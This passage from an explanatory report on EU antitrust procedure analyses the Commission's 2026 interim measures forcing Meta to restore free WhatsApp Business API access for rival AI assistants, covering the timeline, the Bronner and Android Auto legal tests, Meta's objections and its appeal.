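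ICLE supports ending complainants' right to a reasoned decision when the Commission rejects their complaint, which would free officials for stronger cases. It argues that a rival can file a complaint at little cost, while the Commission must spend time on a decision even if the complaint is weak. Opponents, including citizens, non-governmental organisations and lawyers, said the change would weaken checks on the Commission, because complainants can challenge a rejection decision in court. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, and Simon Holmes (2025), in *EU antitrust procedural rules*, defended the present rules as "a careful balance". The 21 respondents that addressed the question were split. Only 11 said that they or their members had filed a formal complaint in the past ten years, so the saving in staff time is uncertain.

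The new investigative powers divide opinion in a similar way. National authorities broadly support all three:

- **Preservation orders** could stop companies from deleting evidence and tell them exactly what to keep. Most respondents thought the effect on legal certainty would be neutral or positive, but most also expected higher costs and a heavier administrative burden.
- **Inspections of remote data** could spare companies some disruption. Respondents said a present-day inspection can cost a company up to €300,000 if officials continue their review in Brussels. Most nevertheless thought that inspections away from company premises would harm rights of defence.
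- **Compulsory interviews** would bring the Commission's antitrust powers closer to those it already has under the DMA. CCIA Europe called a compulsory summons potentially disproportionate. Most respondents said companies rarely refuse an interview, although one lawyers' association said its members advise against them because they are "less predictable" than written answers.

The most difficult argument in the Council may be over whether member states can keep applying stricter national laws to the conduct of a single company. Regulation 1/2003 allows this, and Germany uses such a law against large digital firms. The Commission has raised the possibility of ending the arrangement because different national rules can fragment the EU's market. National authorities want to keep it, especially those in France, Germany and Austria, according to Hogan Lovells. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's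 authority, has suggested that the Commission is unlikely to limit the national laws. If it tried, governments that object could delay the whole revision, including the changes to interim measures.

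## What happened when the Commission used interim measures against Meta over WhatsApp?

The WhatsApp for Business API lets companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp, for instance to send customers order notifications. AI developers used it to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, traced how they arrived. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The assistant Luzia launched on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users.

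### From the ban to the order

Meta rewrote the interface's terms on 15 October 2025 to exclude general-purpose AI assistants. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. The French start-up Agentik, a Spanish rival and the developer of the assistant Poke complained to the Commission, according to GDN Online, and the Commission opened proceedings on 4 December. That day, Ribera said she was weighing interim measures "to ensure that this could not blow up", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Risks Temporary Ban on WhatsApp AI Plan Amid EU Probe* (2025).

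The Commission sent Meta a statement of objections on 9 February 2026, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*. In her June press remarks, Ribera gave the date as 6 March and said Meta offered paid access afterwards. The March date appears to be a mistake, because the Commission's press releases put the statement in February and Meta introduced its fee on 4 March.

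The fee was €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. El Output's *WhatsApp opens the door to rival AI chatbots in Europe* reports that Meta told the Commission it would admit rival assistants for the next 12 months and argued that this reduced the need for immediate intervention. The Commission disagreed. It issued a supplementary statement of objections on 15 April (the date given in PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp*) and said it intended to order Meta to reinstate access.

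According to Schrepel, Meta then offered a month of free access, starting on 13 May, during which the two sides would discuss commitments. The Commission imposed interim measures on 9 June, before that month ended. If Meta kept to its offer, rivals already had free access that day, so the order's immediate effect was to stop the fee from returning a few days later. A free month would have been of little use to a start-up deciding whether to build a product on WhatsApp.

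The order gave Meta five working days to readmit general-purpose assistants on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies. It runs until the Commission's final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover to make it comply.

### How long it took

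The Commission took nearly eight months to act after Meta announced the ban, but the delay looks different from other starting points.

| Starting point | Days until the order |
|---|---|
| Meta announces the ban (15 October 2025) | 237 |
| Commission opens proceedings (4 December 2025) | 187 |
| Ban reaches existing assistants (15 January 2026) | 145 |
| First statement of objections (9 February 2026) | 120 |
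| Supplementary statement of objections (15 April 2026) | 55 |

An assistant already on WhatsApp was completely excluded for 48 of the 145 days, could return for a fee during another 70 and, if Meta kept to its offer, had free access for the other 27. New providers waited longer because Meta had shut them out since October.

The Commission took 120 days to get from its first statement of objections to the order, eight more than in the Broadcom case. Part of the reason is that Meta changed its policy 23 days after receiving the statement, and the Commission took another 42 days to issue its objections to the fee. Rights of defence require the Commission to issue new objections, but this means a company can gain several weeks by replacing one restriction with another, even if that is not its aim.

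Italy acted much sooner than the Commission. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it more prominence than competing services. It extended that case to the new terms in November and imposed interim measures in December, before the ban reached existing assistants. Its open case gave it a head start, but the Commission also had three months' notice of the January deadline and opened proceedings only after 50 days. Norton Rose Fulbright called the Commission's enforcement fast but gave it only a "Bronze-medal" behind other authorities.

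The Italian measures did not secure free access, however. El Output reported that Meta had tried paid access in Italy, at about $0.0691 per message, before offering it more widely. Rivals in Italy therefore got back onto WhatsApp sooner than rivals elsewhere, but on terms the Commission later treated as equivalent to a ban.

The Commission at first left Italy to the Italian authority. Its February statement of objections covered every country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026). Including Italy would have taken the case away from the national authority. The Commission's June announcement does not mention an exception for Italy, and The Next Web's *The EU just ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back* reported that the Commission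 had extended its investigation to Italy. The order for free access therefore appears to cover Italian users too.

### How the Commission applied the legal test

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. Its findings are all provisional, as Article 8 allows, and the Commission will decide in the main investigation whether Meta broke the law.

The Commission found that Meta has "at first sight" dominated the EEA-wide market for consumer communication apps since at least January 2023. It did not need to find that Meta also dominates AI assistants. It is concerned that Meta is using its power in messaging to shut out rivals in AI assistants, a newer market where Meta is one competitor among several.

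The suspected abuse raises a harder legal question because a dominant company is normally free to keep its facilities to itself. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 Court of Justice judgment, refusing a rival access is abusive only under strict conditions. One is that the facility is indispensable, meaning it has no actual or potential substitute. That would be difficult to show for WhatsApp, since people can also reach an AI assistant through its own app or website.

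The Commission avoided the indispensability requirement in *Bronner* by relying on *Android Auto*, a February 2025 judgment. The Court held there that the requirement does not apply when a company developed its infrastructure for others to use, and it treated access already given to others as evidence of that purpose. The Commission reasoned that Meta had built the WhatsApp interface for third parties and had kept it open to them from at least May 2022. It therefore only had to ask whether Meta's conduct departed from normal competition and was capable of excluding rivals. It described the October ban as "an outright refusal to provide access" and found the March fee equivalent to such a refusal.

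This approach is new for the Commission. Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites *Android Auto*. In earlier cases where a dominant company cut off a customer, the Commission and the courts considered the previous supply within the refusal-to-supply rules, whereas the WhatsApp decision treats it as the reason those rules do not apply. The limits of the exception are also unsettled. Public funding is another circumstance that can take a case outside the *Bronner* test, but in April 2026 Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice, argued that the test could still apply to a publicly funded gas pipeline.

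The decision also restricts a common defence in access cases, that a duty to share discourages investment. The Commission found that Meta could no longer raise this argument because it had "already made the business and investment decision to grant access". This protects developers who built products because a platform was open to them, but a company planning a new platform may keep it closed if it expects to be unable to close it later.

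The Commission's argument for urgency and irreparable damage is mostly about timing. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it described this as a "key moment" when smaller companies and new entrants can still challenge large incumbents in AI assistants. If they lost an important route to users now, a final decision several years later might not bring them back. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarised the finding as a risk of irreparable harm from both the ban and the fees that followed.

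That account of how a market might tip is plausible, but the Commission's announcement gave no figures for how many users the rivals reached through WhatsApp or how many rivals were close to leaving the market. The conduct must also harm competition as a whole. Losing WhatsApp is probably much worse for a small assistant designed around messaging than for ChatGPT, so the finding depends on small assistants being important to future competition. Norton Rose Fulbright thought the case looked ideal for reviving interim measures because the threshold "could plausibly be met".

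The Commission brought an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case even though, as Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* pointed out, WhatsApp is already subject to the DMA. This is most likely because none of the DMA's fixed duties clearly requires a messaging service to admit AI assistants. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* also discussed the Commission's choice of law and raised doubts about whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable.

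### Meta's objections

Meta's main factual objection was that AI companies do not need WhatsApp. In February, according to Parameter's *Meta stock hit with antitrust charges over WhatsApp AI war*, it said the business interface was not a critical channel for distributing AI and that many alternatives existed. The Commission rejected this, and under its reading of *Android Auto* it did not have to show that rivals had no other route. The objection still somewhat weakens the case for urgency, because the more easily users can find assistants elsewhere, the less likely exclusion from WhatsApp is to do irreparable damage.

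Meta also argued that technical pressures on its systems justified keeping the chatbots out. The Commission rejected that too, and Ribera said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its policy changes. Meta's willingness to carry the same traffic for a fee weakens its argument. Technical pressures could justify charging for the load to limit heavy use, but not excluding a whole category of company.

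The Commission had good grounds to doubt that the fee restored meaningful access. Chan (2026) noted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" without giving details. At Meta's published rates, an assistant that sends a user ten replies a day would owe between about €15 and €40 a month for that user. A company offering a free assistant could hardly afford this, and a paid service would struggle at the upper end.

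The right price is not necessarily zero. Meta complained that the Commission had let OpenAI "and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Ribera replied that the order only required Meta "to go back to what they were doing by themselves", and that this needed no new engineering. Before the ban, the assistants' replies counted as service messages, which Meta chose not to charge for, so the free terms were Meta's own.

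Even so, the order goes somewhat further than Ribera's description suggests. Meta had offered the free terms for less than a year before changing them, and the order could keep them in place for three years. Schrepel compared the decision with access cases going back to 1974 and found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set a zero price. The decision also leaves open what fee would be lawful. The Commission can set prices for access, as it did for Google's services in two DMA decisions in July 2026, but setting a fair fee for WhatsApp would probably have delayed an order meant to be urgent.

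Interaction, a complainant that develops Poke, said it was "very happy" with the decision, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). The newspaper also reported that the order came days after Meta launched an AI agent for businesses on WhatsApp. Meta's growing commercial interest in AI on the service makes access more valuable to its rivals and gives Meta more reason to resist.

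### After the order

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the EU around July 2026, according to L'Informaticien's *ChatGPT de nouveau disponible sur WhatsApp dans l'UE*. This suggests that Meta complied at least in part. It also gives some support to Meta's complaint about who benefits, because OpenAI needed the help less than the start-ups Ribera hoped to protect.

Meta appealed to the General Court in August. In *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, Ferrari and Hirst (2026) described the appeal as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, confirmed the appeal but did not mention a request to suspend the order. Meta must keep access free during the appeal unless a court suspends the order, as one did in the IMS Health case. There was no public sign of a suspension by early December 2026.

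The Commission's reliance on *Android Auto* is an obvious point for Meta to attack. If the General Court decides that *Bronner* applies after all, the Commission would have to defend its prima facie finding under a much stricter test. At this stage, though, the Commission only needs to show serious doubts about whether Meta's conduct was legal, and an unsettled point of law may be enough.

The main investigation continues and has no legal deadline. Ribera said she hoped the Commission would decide the case before the three years are up.
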